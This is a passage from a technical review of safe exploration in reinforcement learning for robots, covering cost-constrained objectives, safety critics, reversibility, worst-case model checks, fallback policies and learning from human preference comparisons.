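where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode might go. If every step on the ledge costs 1 and d is 25, the robot may spend 25 steps per episode on the ledge on average. Many papers discount later costs as well as later rewards, including *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which infers the costs from people's preferences. Because cost and reward are separate, designers don't have to decide in advance how many broken vases a newly explored room is worth.

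The limit applies only to the average cost per episode. Suppose a robot stays off the ledge in 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth on it. Its average cost is 25, so it satisfies the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected cost from limits on the probability of harm and limits that apply in every state. A policy can satisfy the first kind of limit and violate the other two.

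In the dissertation *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang (2023) warns that constraining the expected cost while ignoring rare, very bad outcomes can be hazardous. Yang instead constrains the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst share of episodes. In the example, the worst 10% of the 40 episodes have an average cost of 250, ten times the limit, so the policy would fail this stricter constraint.

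### A price for violations

Most of the methods below enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ that works as a price per unit of cost. If R is the policy's expected return and C its expected cost, the problem becomes

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of R − λ(C − d)

The program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it changes the price:

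λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η sets the size of the change. While the robot exceeds the limit, the price rises and harmful states become less attractive. When the robot stays below the limit, the price falls, possibly to zero, at which point the cost no longer affects training.

In the earlier example of a skill reward, the designers subtract a fixed 0.5 whenever the robot lies on the floor, then have to wait to see how much harm remains. A multiplier instead lets them choose how much harm to allow, and the program searches for the penalty.

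### Two safe places and a ledge

Suppose a robot can divide its time freely among a hallway, a workshop and a ledge, and its only objective is to maximise state entropy. The table shows the best it can do under each of three rules.

| Limit on time on the ledge | Hallway | Workshop | Ledge | State entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.95 |
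| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

The 10% cap reduces entropy by 0.15, and a complete ban reduces it by another 0.26. Restricting time on the ledge therefore reduces coverage, at least when the coverage score includes the dangerous places. Under the cap, the robot still spends the full 10% of its time on the ledge, because a little more time there adds more entropy than the same time in the hallway. Over two million steps of pretraining, that is 200,000 steps on the ledge.

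A higher price would not keep the robot off the ledge completely. In this example, the share of time it spends there is

p = 1 / (1 + 2e^λ)

With no penalty, p, the share of steps spent on the ledge, is one third. It falls to 10% at a penalty of 1.50 and to 0.34% at a penalty of 5, which is still about 6,700 steps out of two million. No finite penalty brings it to zero, because the entropy gained from each visit to the ledge grows without limit as visits become rarer. Penalties therefore work less well against this exploration objective than against an ordinary task reward. A cleaning robot with nothing to clean on the ledge, for example, would stay away at any positive penalty. Designers who want to prevent every visit have to block the action instead of penalising it.

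The program also has to find the right penalty. If the penalty starts at 0 and η is 2, the robot spends 33% of its time on the ledge in the first round, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The penalty rises only because the robot keeps exceeding the limit, so preventing harm during learning requires an additional safeguard.

### Even coverage within a limit

Constrained Entropy Maximization (*CEM*; Yang and Spaan, 2023) applies the same idea to robots with too many possible states to count. It replaces the return in the constrained problem with the entropy of the states the policy visits during an episode. The agent receives the cost signal but no task reward. Yang and Spaan leave the costs undiscounted because real limits often apply to a total. For example, an electric car's battery holds the same charge whether the car uses it early or late in the trip.

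CEM estimates entropy from the distances between neighbouring states, as APT does. But APT turns each distance into a reward for reaching that state, while CEM estimates the entropy of the whole policy and adjusts the policy to raise it. Running every small adjustment in the environment would take too long, so CEM reuses the states it has just collected and gives more weight to those the adjusted policy would visit more often. This works only for small changes, so CEM collects new data once the distribution of states has moved by a set amount.

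In each round, CEM runs a batch of episodes and calculates their average cost. It raises the penalty weight if the average is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below, then adjusts the policy to increase entropy minus the weight times the cost. Total costs over long episodes vary too much to be a good guide to how the policy should change, so CEM uses discounted costs to choose the direction of the change and undiscounted costs to set the weight. Yang and Spaan show that this leaves the solution approximately unchanged if an episode is much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that is 100 steps.

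CEM was tested in five simulated environments, with ten runs in each. In the simplest, a point moves around a flat area with a hazard in the middle. In another, a car on a hill incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends too far to the left. In a third, a cart balancing a pole has to stay within a certain region. The last two are Safety Gym tasks with the task reward turned off.

MEPOL, a comparison method from *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020), maximises state entropy without considering cost. It explored very well in all five environments and broke the cost limit. This comes close to the test that URLB lacks, in which researchers log an unrestrained agent's costs as it explores. However, no matching agent was trained on a task during this phase.

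The other comparison method was SAC-λ, in two versions. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes it as an algorithm with separate critics for reward and cost, and adjustable weights for randomness and safety. It maximises the randomness of the agent's actions, which need not take the agent anywhere new. Both versions learned to stay within the limit, but they explored poorly in the flat area and in the two Safety Gym tasks, even the one that received an extra reward for unfamiliar states. Only CEM both explored widely and ended up within the limit.

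CEM's results show that the finished policy can be safe on average, but the agent may break the limit during training. According to Yang's dissertation, the agent trains in a controlled setting where unsafe interactions are allowed.

Yang and Spaan then used the finished policies to guide new agents learning the two Safety Gym tasks. The guide influenced the new agent's actions and took over when the agent began to act unsafely. Agents guided by the CEM policy earned high rewards quickly and stayed safe. Those guided by the overcautious SAC-λ policy were safe but learned the task less well than agents with no guide. Those guided by the MEPOL policy learned quickly but were not noticeably safer than agents starting from scratch. The MEPOL comparison is somewhat uneven because Yang and Spaan turned off the takeover for that policy. This was reasonable, since an unsafe policy is poorly suited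 to correcting unsafe behaviour, but the missing takeover may explain part of the difference in safety.

### Safe skills for a two-armed robot

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, put a limit on skill learning instead of coverage. Their robot, AMBIDEX, has two arms with 14 joints in total and stands at a table with a box on it. The skill reward comes from LSD, which favours large movements, so the researchers expected many of the skills to be dangerous. They define five kinds of unsafe state:

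- a joint is beyond 95% of its physical limit
- a joint turns faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact force of 100 newtons or more acts on the robot
- a hand moves faster than 2 metres per second
- the box leaves the area the robot can reach

An indicator I(s) is 1 in any of these states and 0 otherwise. The robot has to learn skills that differ as much as possible while keeping its probability of being in an unsafe state below a small number ε.

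A penalty that arrives when the box falls off the table is too late to prevent the push that sent it there. Kim and colleagues therefore train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely the current behaviour is to lead to an unsafe state. Its value follows the rule

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

where γ_safe is a discount factor and a′ is the next action. In an unsafe state, the value is 1. In a safe state, it is the discounted average of the values that may come next. Suppose that γ_safe is 0.9 and the box is certain to fall in three steps. The value is then 0.9³, or about 0.73. If there is only an even chance that it will fall, the value is about 0.36. The factor 1 − I(s) stops the count at the first unsafe state, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

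The policy then maximises

Q_skill(s, a, z) − λ(Q_safe(s, a) − ε)

where Q_skill estimates the future skill reward for code z. The program adjusts λ during training, as before.

In each training episode, the program draws three random skills and runs them one after another for 100 steps each. The sequence matters because a skill that is safe from a resting position may be dangerous if the previous skill left the arms outstretched. Kim and colleagues simulated 16,000 copies of the robot in parallel and completed the skill training within 12 hours on one graphics processor.

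Kim and colleagues counted an episode as unsafe if the robot entered an unsafe state even once, and the *safety rate* is the share of episodes without a violation. Lowering ε raised the safety rate without clearly reducing the skill reward, whereas in the ledge example every restriction reduced the entropy. This may be because the robot could find many different ways to move the box without hitting it hard. Kim and colleagues do not expect the result to hold for other objectives, constraints or robots.

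The skills also remained fairly safe when the researchers used them in ways the robot had not practised. Changing how long each skill ran made almost no difference to safety. When random sequences of skills continued past the 300 steps used in training, the safety rate fell gradually but stayed above 90%.

Kim and colleagues next gave the robot three downstream tasks: turning the box to a target orientation, moving it to a target position, and doing both. A second policy learned which skill to use at each moment, with no penalty for unsafe states. When it chose from skills learned without constraints, the safety rate was almost zero throughout. With the constrained skills, the robot was much safer and learned the tasks faster. A robot that learned each task from scratch with its own safety critic was the slowest to learn.

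Surprisingly, the constrained robot learned faster. Kim and colleagues suspect that the constraints left fewer actions to search through. Their fifth constraint probably also helped by keeping the box within reach, where the robot could still turn and place it. They acknowledge that this constraint depends on the kind of task and would be wrong for a robot that has to throw things. Designers who write a cost function before they know the task may therefore rule out behaviour they later want.

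The near-zero rate for unconstrained skills is also less alarming than it looks, because one brief violation of any of the five limits fails an episode. A robot that exceeded the speed limit once would get the same score as one that repeatedly struck the table.

The evidence that the constrained skills are safe has two weaknesses. The shaded bands in the learning curves show variation over the 16,000 parallel episodes, so even narrow bands would be weak evidence that a second training run would produce equally safe skills. The experiments also took place entirely in simulation, and a force of 95 newtons in the simulator might be 110 newtons on the physical robot.

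### Adding up rewards and penalties

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for unsafe states from the skill reward and train as usual. *SLIM* (Emukpere, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated robot arm with a 5-centimetre cube. The agent has three rewards: one that increases as the gripper approaches the cube, LSD's skill reward, and one that is −1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

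The sizes of these rewards differ greatly. The first is 1 divided by the sum of a small constant and the square of the distance to the cube. At 10 centimetres, if distances are in metres and the constant is negligible, it equals 100, so a penalty of 1 hardly changes the total. But putting the rewards on the same scale before adding them did not solve the problem. The arm learned some grasping and lifting with the raw sum, but mostly failed to grasp with the rescaled one. In both cases, its movements were less varied than with the method Emukpere and colleagues propose.

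Emukpere and colleagues train a separate critic for each reward. Each critic estimates the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action. The program rescales these advantages before adding them with equal weights. The agent learned to grasp the cube and move it in many directions. It was as safe as the agent trained with Kim and colleagues' method, which in this environment learned to push the cube safely but not to pick it up. Emukpere and colleagues suspect that the rewards interfere with each other when a single critic learns their sum, but they leave the cause for further study.

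They also removed each of the three rewards in turn. Without the safety reward, the arm still moved the cube in many directions, but it overextended itself to earn more skill reward. With only the skill and safety rewards, it stopped knocking the cube off the table but moved it in fewer ways, much like the loss of coverage in the ledge example. The reward for approaching the cube made up for this loss. A person had to decide that the cube matters to include that reward, so SLIM gets part of its variety from outside guidance.

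SLIM scores well on safety but sets no limit on harm. Its safety weight is fixed, so it doesn't rise if the robot behaves dangerously. Its scores are also hard to compare with those of Kim and colleagues, because SLIM reports the share of safe states instead of safe episodes. When the arm had to move cubes along set paths, at least 99.97% of states were safe. If the other 0.03% were scattered at random, about 9% of 300-step episodes would contain at least one unsafe state.

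### Learning on a physical robot

Few of these methods have been used outside simulation. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition (URSA), which was used to train a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with five hours of data from the robot itself. URSA learns a world model and trains mostly inside that model, which reduces wear on the robot.

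Grillotti and colleagues define safe states by hand as those in which the robot is sufficiently upright. The cost is 0.7 minus a posture score, so it is positive only when the score is below 0.7. A cost critic C(s, z) estimates the discounted sum of future costs, and URSA trains the policy to keep this estimate at or below zero for every skill. Its multipliers are networks that can assign a different weight to each combination of state and skill. Where the safety weight is high, URSA rewards neither speed nor accurate performance of the skill, and trains the robot only to get upright.

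The limit of zero does not rule out unsafe states, because upright steps can have negative costs that offset unsafe ones. If the posture score runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly upright step has a cost of −0.3 and a step lying flat has a cost of 0.7. Ignoring discounting, seven upright steps cancel out three on the ground. In a second experiment, where the robot learned to follow speed commands, the cost could not go below zero. Good posture then cannot offset unsafe steps, so a limit of zero rules out every unsafe state, provided that the critic is accurate. As a further safeguard in both experiments, URSA never stores the features of an unsafe state in its collection of target skills.

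The robot learned a variety of gaits, and in simulation its skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of two other methods. When some of the physical robot's joints or legs were disabled, its method did better than the others in three of five cases. Grillotti and colleagues do not report how often the robot fell during the five hours. The experiment therefore shows that a constrained robot can learn useful gaits on real hardware, but not how much the constraint reduced damage.

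In URSA's main experiment, only the descriptions of the robot's skills were unsupervised. The robot received a task reward for moving forward and staying stable, and a person had to carry it back when it left the training area. Grillotti and colleagues would like future versions to learn the boundaries of safe behaviour from data, since a hand-written definition may not suit a changing environment.

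### When the critic underestimates the cost

A safety critic can also be wrong, and training tends to make it underestimate costs, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a robot has two actions, each with a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average. But a robot trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lower estimate, which will be 8 three times out of four. The estimate for the chosen action therefore averages 9, although the true cost is still 10. With ten such actions, the average falls to just above 8.

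An estimate that is too low also lowers the estimates for the states leading up to it, because a critic learns the cost of one state partly from its estimate for the next. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested two established algorithms for constrained problems, one of which uses a Lagrange multiplier. They compared the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training, in several environments.

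Their remedy, MICE, gives the agent a memory of the unsafe states it has recently visited. When the agent reaches a new state, the program finds the ten most similar states in this memory and calculates an extra cost:

c_I = √(Σ K), with K = ξ / (distance² + ξ)

where ξ is 0.001. For a state identical to a remembered one, K is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Never Give Up, the exploration method that did best with practice in Craftax, uses a similar calculation to reward states that are unlike those in memory. MICE turns it round and makes states costly if they are like remembered dangers. A balancing factor reduces the extra cost when the critic starts to overestimate, so that the agent does not become needlessly timid.

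Gao and colleagues tested MICE with six random seeds on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. MICE broke the cost limit much less than the other methods and earned similar rewards. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the extra cost apparently has to be added in the right places.

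In the running tasks, the researchers report zero constraint violations throughout training. Because the limit in these tests was 25, this means only that the average cost never rose above 25. The robots may still have exceeded the speed limit many times. The researchers also tried a limit of 0 in one of the navigation tasks and report that the agent complied.

All of these agents had a task reward, so it is unclear how well MICE would work in unsupervised pretraining. The critic could underestimate costs more there, because novelty rewards favour rarely visited states, where it has the least data and probably makes the largest errors. For example, a novelty reward could lead an agent to a ledge whose danger the critic underestimates.

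The damage also depends on how the program sets the penalty for costs. CEM uses measured costs, so the penalty keeps rising as long as the robot exceeds the limit, even if the critic is too optimistic. Kim and colleagues' method sets the penalty from the safety critic's own estimate. If that estimate is too low, the program may treat a dangerous robot as safe and lower the penalty. Their high safety rates suggest that this did not happen much in their simulations, where the critic could learn from 16,000 robots at once. A single physical robot would give it far less data.

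MICE cannot help with a danger the robot has never encountered, because its memory holds only unsafe states that the robot has already entered. It adds no extra cost for falling from the ledge until the robot has fallen once.

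## Can the agent avoid harm while it is still learning?

A robot that learns with CEM ends up with a policy that keeps its average cost within the limit, but it may exceed the limit many times while it is learning. In a real building, the damage would happen during those early episodes.

Suppose the limit is 25 per episode and training takes 1,000 episodes. If the robot's average cost starts at 200 and falls steadily to 25, the finished policy is acceptable, but the robot has run up a total cost of about 112,500. A robot that kept to the limit from the beginning would average no more than 25,000 in total. It has to satisfy

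J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n = 1, …, N

where πₙ is the policy it uses in episode n, J_c is the expected cost and d is the limit.

Meeting the limit in every episode is harder than meeting it once learning is over, because the agent has to judge a policy before trying it. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, say this is impossible for an agent that starts with no information, since some of its early actions will inevitably be harmful. Designers therefore have to supply something in advance, such as a rough map, a safe policy, a model with known error bounds or a place to practise.

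### Staying where there is a way back

Many exploration algorithms have proofs that they learn efficiently, but these proofs usually assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because after a crash it can't fly back to where it was. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) lists "fatal states", which an agent can never leave, among the things that break the assumption.

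Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this assumption into a safety requirement. Suppose an operator may recall the robot at a random moment. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if the robot also has a return policy for which

P(the robot gets back to its home state) ≥ δ

The designers choose the home state and δ. They also supply a belief about the environment, which is a set of possible environments with a probability for each.

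The same return policy has to work across these possible environments. If a basement has two exits, one of which is a trap, and a robot can't tell which, going down there is unsafe even though a way back always exists. Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against simply labelling states as safe or unsafe, because the danger depends on the policy as well as the state. A wet patch of floor that seldom traps the robot may be safe enough to cross once but not 100 times.

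Finding out whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a program can check quickly. It guarantees that a policy is δ-safe, but it also rules out some δ-safe policies. In one of their grid worlds, where a step had a 20% chance of stranding the agent, the method estimated the risk at 40%.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, with terrain data from an orbiting camera. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty in its height map over 15,000 steps.

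| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much as it did. A rover that planned using the average of the possible environments, ignoring the uncertainty about which was real, did as badly as the unrestricted one.

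In the earlier ledge example, by contrast, every restriction reduced coverage because the robot could always leave the ledge. A trapped rover learns almost nothing more. Caution therefore helps exploration when the harm also stops the robot from exploring and nobody rescues it.

The 98% also applies to each plan, and the program makes a new plan after every step, so small risks could add up over a long run.

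*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that learns to predict a safety score for each state. The agent enters only states that it can classify as safe and from which it can return to the region it already considered safe. Among the states that might enlarge this region, it visits the one whose safety score it is least certain about.

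### Learning what cannot be undone

A robot in an unfamiliar building may not have a usable map, so other researchers have tried to have the agent learn from experience which actions it can undo. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other returns the environment to its starting condition. The program also learns to estimate how well the reset policy would do from each state. When the estimate is low, the program aborts the attempt to keep the agent from entering a state it can't return from. In their experiments, the agent needed far fewer manual resets and took fewer actions that led to irreversible states. But it still had to learn the estimate, and it made some irreversible mistakes.

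Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that needs no designated starting condition. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it as training a network to predict whether a transition between two states is more likely than the reverse. A robot that moves chairs will see them go from the desk to the wall and back, but it will see vases go only from intact to broken. The network can therefore learn without a human label that breaking a vase is irreversible. This would suit unsupervised pretraining, because the order of events is available even without a task.

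The judgement depends on how far ahead the program looks. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using a fixed time window, which can miss a slow return. For example, a robot that takes the lift to another floor may need ten minutes to get back, and a short window would make the trip look permanent. The method also applies one threshold everywhere, which designers have to retune for each environment. *Learning to Undo* replaces the network with a running estimate of reversibility, whose time horizon designers can change without retraining. It also adds an explicit rollback step, although on a physical robot this cannot reverse damage such as a broken vase.

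"When to Ask for Help" uses a reversibility classifier to decide when the agent needs a person to intervene. Researchers have also begun to measure how much irreversibility matters. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, includes reversibility as one of its dimensions.

### Which harms are reversible?

Whether a harm is reversible depends on who has to reverse it. Some examples for the office robot are:

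| Event | Can the robot undo it? | Can a person undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| It pushes a chair aside | Usually | Yes |
| It falls on its side | Only if it can get up | Yes |
| Its battery runs out in a corridor | No | Yes |
| It wears out a joint | No | By replacing the part |
| It breaks a vase | No | Only by replacing it, if that is possible |
| It injures someone | No | Not always, even with treatment |

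A rule against irreversible actions would cover the last four rows if the program can detect the change. If the state description includes only the robot's position, the robot can break a vase and return to where it started, and the trip will look reversible.

Reversible actions can be harmful too. For example, a robot could block a fire exit during an evacuation and move away afterwards. People also want some irreversible actions, such as permanently removing a stain, so a cleaning robot that avoided them all would be useless. Irreversibility is a good warning sign for an exploring robot, but it can't replace a judgement about harm.

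### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Many machines already have a safe way of operating, even if it isn't a very good one. Huang and colleagues use such a policy to explore safely without a task reward. During exploration, the agent knows the cost of every action in every state and must keep its expected cost below a limit τ in every episode, where an episode can cost at most 1. Afterwards, someone supplies any task reward and possibly a different cost limit. The agent must then compute a safe policy whose return is within ε of the best safe one, without exploring further.

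The designers must supply a baseline policy with an expected cost of at most τ − κ, and they must know the margin κ. The method, SWEET, begins by running only this baseline and learning a model of the environment. For any policy π, it can then calculate an estimated cost V̂(π) and an upper bound U(π) on the estimate's error. Once it knows enough about the baseline, it also allows policies for which, in the simplest version,

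V̂(π) + U(π) ≤ τ

It runs whichever of these policies has the largest U, because it can learn the most from that one. The new data reduces the uncertainty, so more policies meet the condition. Exploration stops when the largest U is small enough.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every exploration episode satisfies the limit. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and with a limit only on exploration, the number of episodes needed is at most about

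(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. Without any limit, the corresponding figure is HS²A/ε², which matches the best earlier result.

The "nearly no additional" in the paper's title refers to how these figures grow with the number of states, the number of actions and the required accuracy. Safe exploration may still require many more episodes. If ε and Δ are both 0.1 and κ is 0.05, the bound with safe exploration is 500 times the bound without it. If the later task has its own safety limit, also with a gap of 0.1, the factor rises to about 10,000. These are upper bounds, so an agent might need fewer episodes, but a narrow safety margin greatly increases the bound.

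A limit on expected cost permits rare, high-cost episodes, and the proof uses this. The agent has to learn enough to plan for any later task, so it may need to visit places whose cost is too high for frequent visits. If the limit τ is 0.1, the baseline costs 0.05 and a trip along the ledge costs 1, SWEET can take the ledge in 5% of episodes with no violations counted. This is acceptable if a trip scratches the robot, but not if it destroys the robot.

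A large, unknown building would cause further problems. The bound grows with the square of the number of states, and ten sensors with ten possible readings each give ten billion states. Huang and colleagues also have a version whose bound depends on the number of features that describe the environment instead, but it needs a set of candidate models that is known to include the true one. Both versions assume that somebody has specified the costs and found a baseline that is safe in this building.

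### Acting only where the worst case is safe

Another way to judge an untried policy is to ask how bad it could be according to every model that fits the data so far. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, build an exploration method on this idea. In its first stage, which has no task reward, the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖] subject to max over f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

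where σ is the model's uncertainty about what will happen next, and f ranges over the plausible models. In the version for camera images, the plausible models are an ensemble of neural networks and σ is their disagreement, much like the Disagreement reward in URLB.

Suppose the limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 30 for a route along the ledge. The average is about 12, so an agent that relied on the average would take the route. ActSafe rules it out because one model predicts 30. The models' disagreement makes the ledge attractive to explore, but it also keeps the robot away. The robot has to collect data on safer routes nearby, and can try the ledge only if all five predictions are 25 or below.

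Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit. They also prove that the agent eventually learns a near-optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding step by step from its starting policies. The agent would therefore not explore a safe room if the passage leading to it never met the worst-case test. The proof assumes at least one safe starting policy, a known cost function and an environment whose responses change smoothly, with known bounds on their complexity.

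The researchers tested ActSafe on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with a type of model that comes close to the theory. The agent explored for ten episodes. ActSafe incurred no safety cost, while a version that used only the average prediction broke the limit, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe also earned a lower reward than the other two.

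For robots that learn from images, the method allows a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which the agent doesn't have to act safely. The reason, according to As and colleagues, is that a neural network with random weights cannot judge danger without some prior knowledge. They compare the warm-up to a controlled or supervised setting and note that it supplies less than 5% of the data. But the warm-up is still a tenth as long as URLB's pretraining, and it comes when the robot has learned the least about its surroundings.

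In Safety Gym, with ten seeds per task, ActSafe broke the cost limit far less than the other methods after the warm-up. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method, but LAMBDA's costs were much higher. In three harder tasks where reward was rare, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the limit once. Exploration without a task can therefore be both useful and fairly safe in these simulations.

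The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. Five networks can all make the same wrong prediction, for example if none of their training data includes a glass door. Using the worst of the five predictions is then no more cautious than using the average.

### A cautious policy in reserve

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid the unsafe warm-up by giving the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. Designers can train this *prior policy* in a simulator or on existing records. Their method, SOOPER, lets the robot follow its exploring policy as long as

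cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

Here Q is a deliberately high estimate of the cost that would follow if the robot took the proposed action and then handed control to the prior policy. The factor γᵗ discounts later costs. For example, the limit might be 25 and the robot might already have incurred a cost of 10. If the estimate is 12, the robot may go ahead, but if it is 16, the prior policy takes over. The estimate includes an extra amount for uncertainty, so the prior policy takes over earlier in unfamiliar places.

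The agent practises inside its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the prior policy would have to take over. The agent then receives only the reward that the prior policy could be expected to earn in a bad case. It therefore benefits from finding safe routes that do better than the prior policy. An added reward for uncertainty encourages it to explore and enlarge the set of policies it can safely use.

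Wendl and colleagues criticise ActSafe because its first stage trains behaviour unrelated to the task, which wastes computation and allows the agent to perform badly during that stage. This criticism matters less for unsupervised pretraining, where designers want broad experience before they know the task. SOOPER trains with a task reward, so its results don't show how well it would explore without one.

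In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy under altered physics and then let the agent learn under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five and did at least as well as every other method that also stayed within it. The researchers then trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a simulator, and learning continued on the real car. In five runs with different seeds, the car stayed within the limit throughout and eventually earned about twice as much reward as with the prior policy. The researchers reported the cost throughout learning on real hardware, unlike in the URSA experiment with a walking robot.

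The proof assumes that the prior policy is, with high probability, at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, which is a demanding assumption in an unfamiliar building. In one test, the researchers trained the prior policy on two million recorded steps. On a physical robot, someone would have to collect those steps first, and doing so may itself cause harm. Wendl and colleagues list two open problems: guaranteeing that the agent avoids particular states with high probability, and learning in one continuous run without resets. Both matter for harms such as falling from the ledge, because a single fall could damage the robot beyond repair.

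### Rehearsing without a task

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* allows unsafe actions in the first training phase so that the second phase can be safe. In the first phase, an agent called the *guide* learns in a controlled setting without a task reward. It receives the cost signal and an intrinsic reward for moving as far as it can at each step. Once the designers choose a task, a new agent, the *student*, learns it in the target environment with the guide's help.

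The guide helps in two ways. As in the CEM tests, it takes over when the student acts unsafely, here from the first cost until the end of the episode. The student also earns extra reward for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose:

r′ = r + β ln π_guide(a|s)

where r is the task reward and β is the student's current penalty weight for costs, so imitation counts for more while the student is unsafe.

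The researchers tested this on three Safety Gym navigation tasks, using ten seeds and 1,000-step episodes. The easiest task had one hazard and a cost limit of 5. The next had four hazards, four vases and a limit of 8. The hardest had eight hazards and a vase, which moved to new positions in every episode, and a limit of 25. The student with its guide stayed within the limit throughout training in all three tasks. The only other method that did so was EGPO, which had help from an expert already trained on the target task.

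Two standard algorithms were no safer on the real task when they started from a policy safely pretrained on the same rehearsal task, and they sometimes learned the real task less well. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may not make learning safer either, since it also starts from the pretrained policy and lets the new reward change it. Keeping the guide as a separate, fixed policy avoids this problem.

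How the guide intervened also mattered. When the researchers gradually reduced the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule, the student was unsafe in the two harder tasks. In the easiest task, a student that always acted for itself broke the limit early in training, and one that learned only from the guide's actions never found a good safe policy.

According to a short theorem, a guide that is safe in rehearsal is also safe in reality if the differences between the two don't affect expected costs and the real cost limit is no stricter. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about expected costs. In the experiments, the rehearsal had the same hazards, physics and costs as the real task, and differed only in that the robot couldn't sense the goal. The results therefore show that safe behaviour can carry over to a new task in a familiar kind of environment, but the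 experiments didn't test the move from a simulator to a real building. The researchers acknowledge that the guide may not provide useful safety information if the costs or the robot's typical paths change.

Even when what was learned in rehearsal carries over, the guide takes over only after the student has incurred a cost. In Safety Gym, this may mean driving briefly into a hazard that the robot can still drive out of. On a real ledge, the robot would already be falling when the guide took over. SOOPER hands over before the predicted cost gets too high, which would suit such dangers better if the prediction is right.

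The reported figures also leave out any harm done during rehearsal. The researchers point out that many students can share one guide, which spreads the effort of training it over many tasks. This works well if the rehearsal takes place in a simulator, but in a laboratory with real vases, any broken during rehearsal still count as harm.

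## Can people steer exploration without writing a cost function?

A cost signal works only if somebody can define harm in terms that a program can measure. Kim and colleagues could do this for joint speeds and contact forces, but many unwanted behaviours are hard to define even though people recognise them easily. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* gives the example of a robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. The water may arrive safely without any joint exceeding its limit, but few people would want it carried this way. A designer who prohibited this would still have to anticipate other unwanted ways of carrying the glass, such as on the head, an elbow or a foot. Several research groups have therefore tried having people judge the robot's behaviour and training the program on their judgements.

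### From comparisons to a reward

The most common method shows a person two short clips of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. A neural network, the *preference model*, gives every step in a clip a score. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total scores of the two clips. The model then predicts the person's choice with the logistic formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

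Suppose the robot carries the glass in its hand in clip 1, which scores 2, and on its back in clip 2, which scores 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This value is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if she picks clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. After training, the network can score steps that nobody has judged, and the program can use these scores as a reward.

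The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.73, so the model learns a ranking but not the threshold for acceptable behaviour that a cost limit sets. If both clips show the robot hitting someone, the person still has to choose one.

### Keeping skills in preferred places

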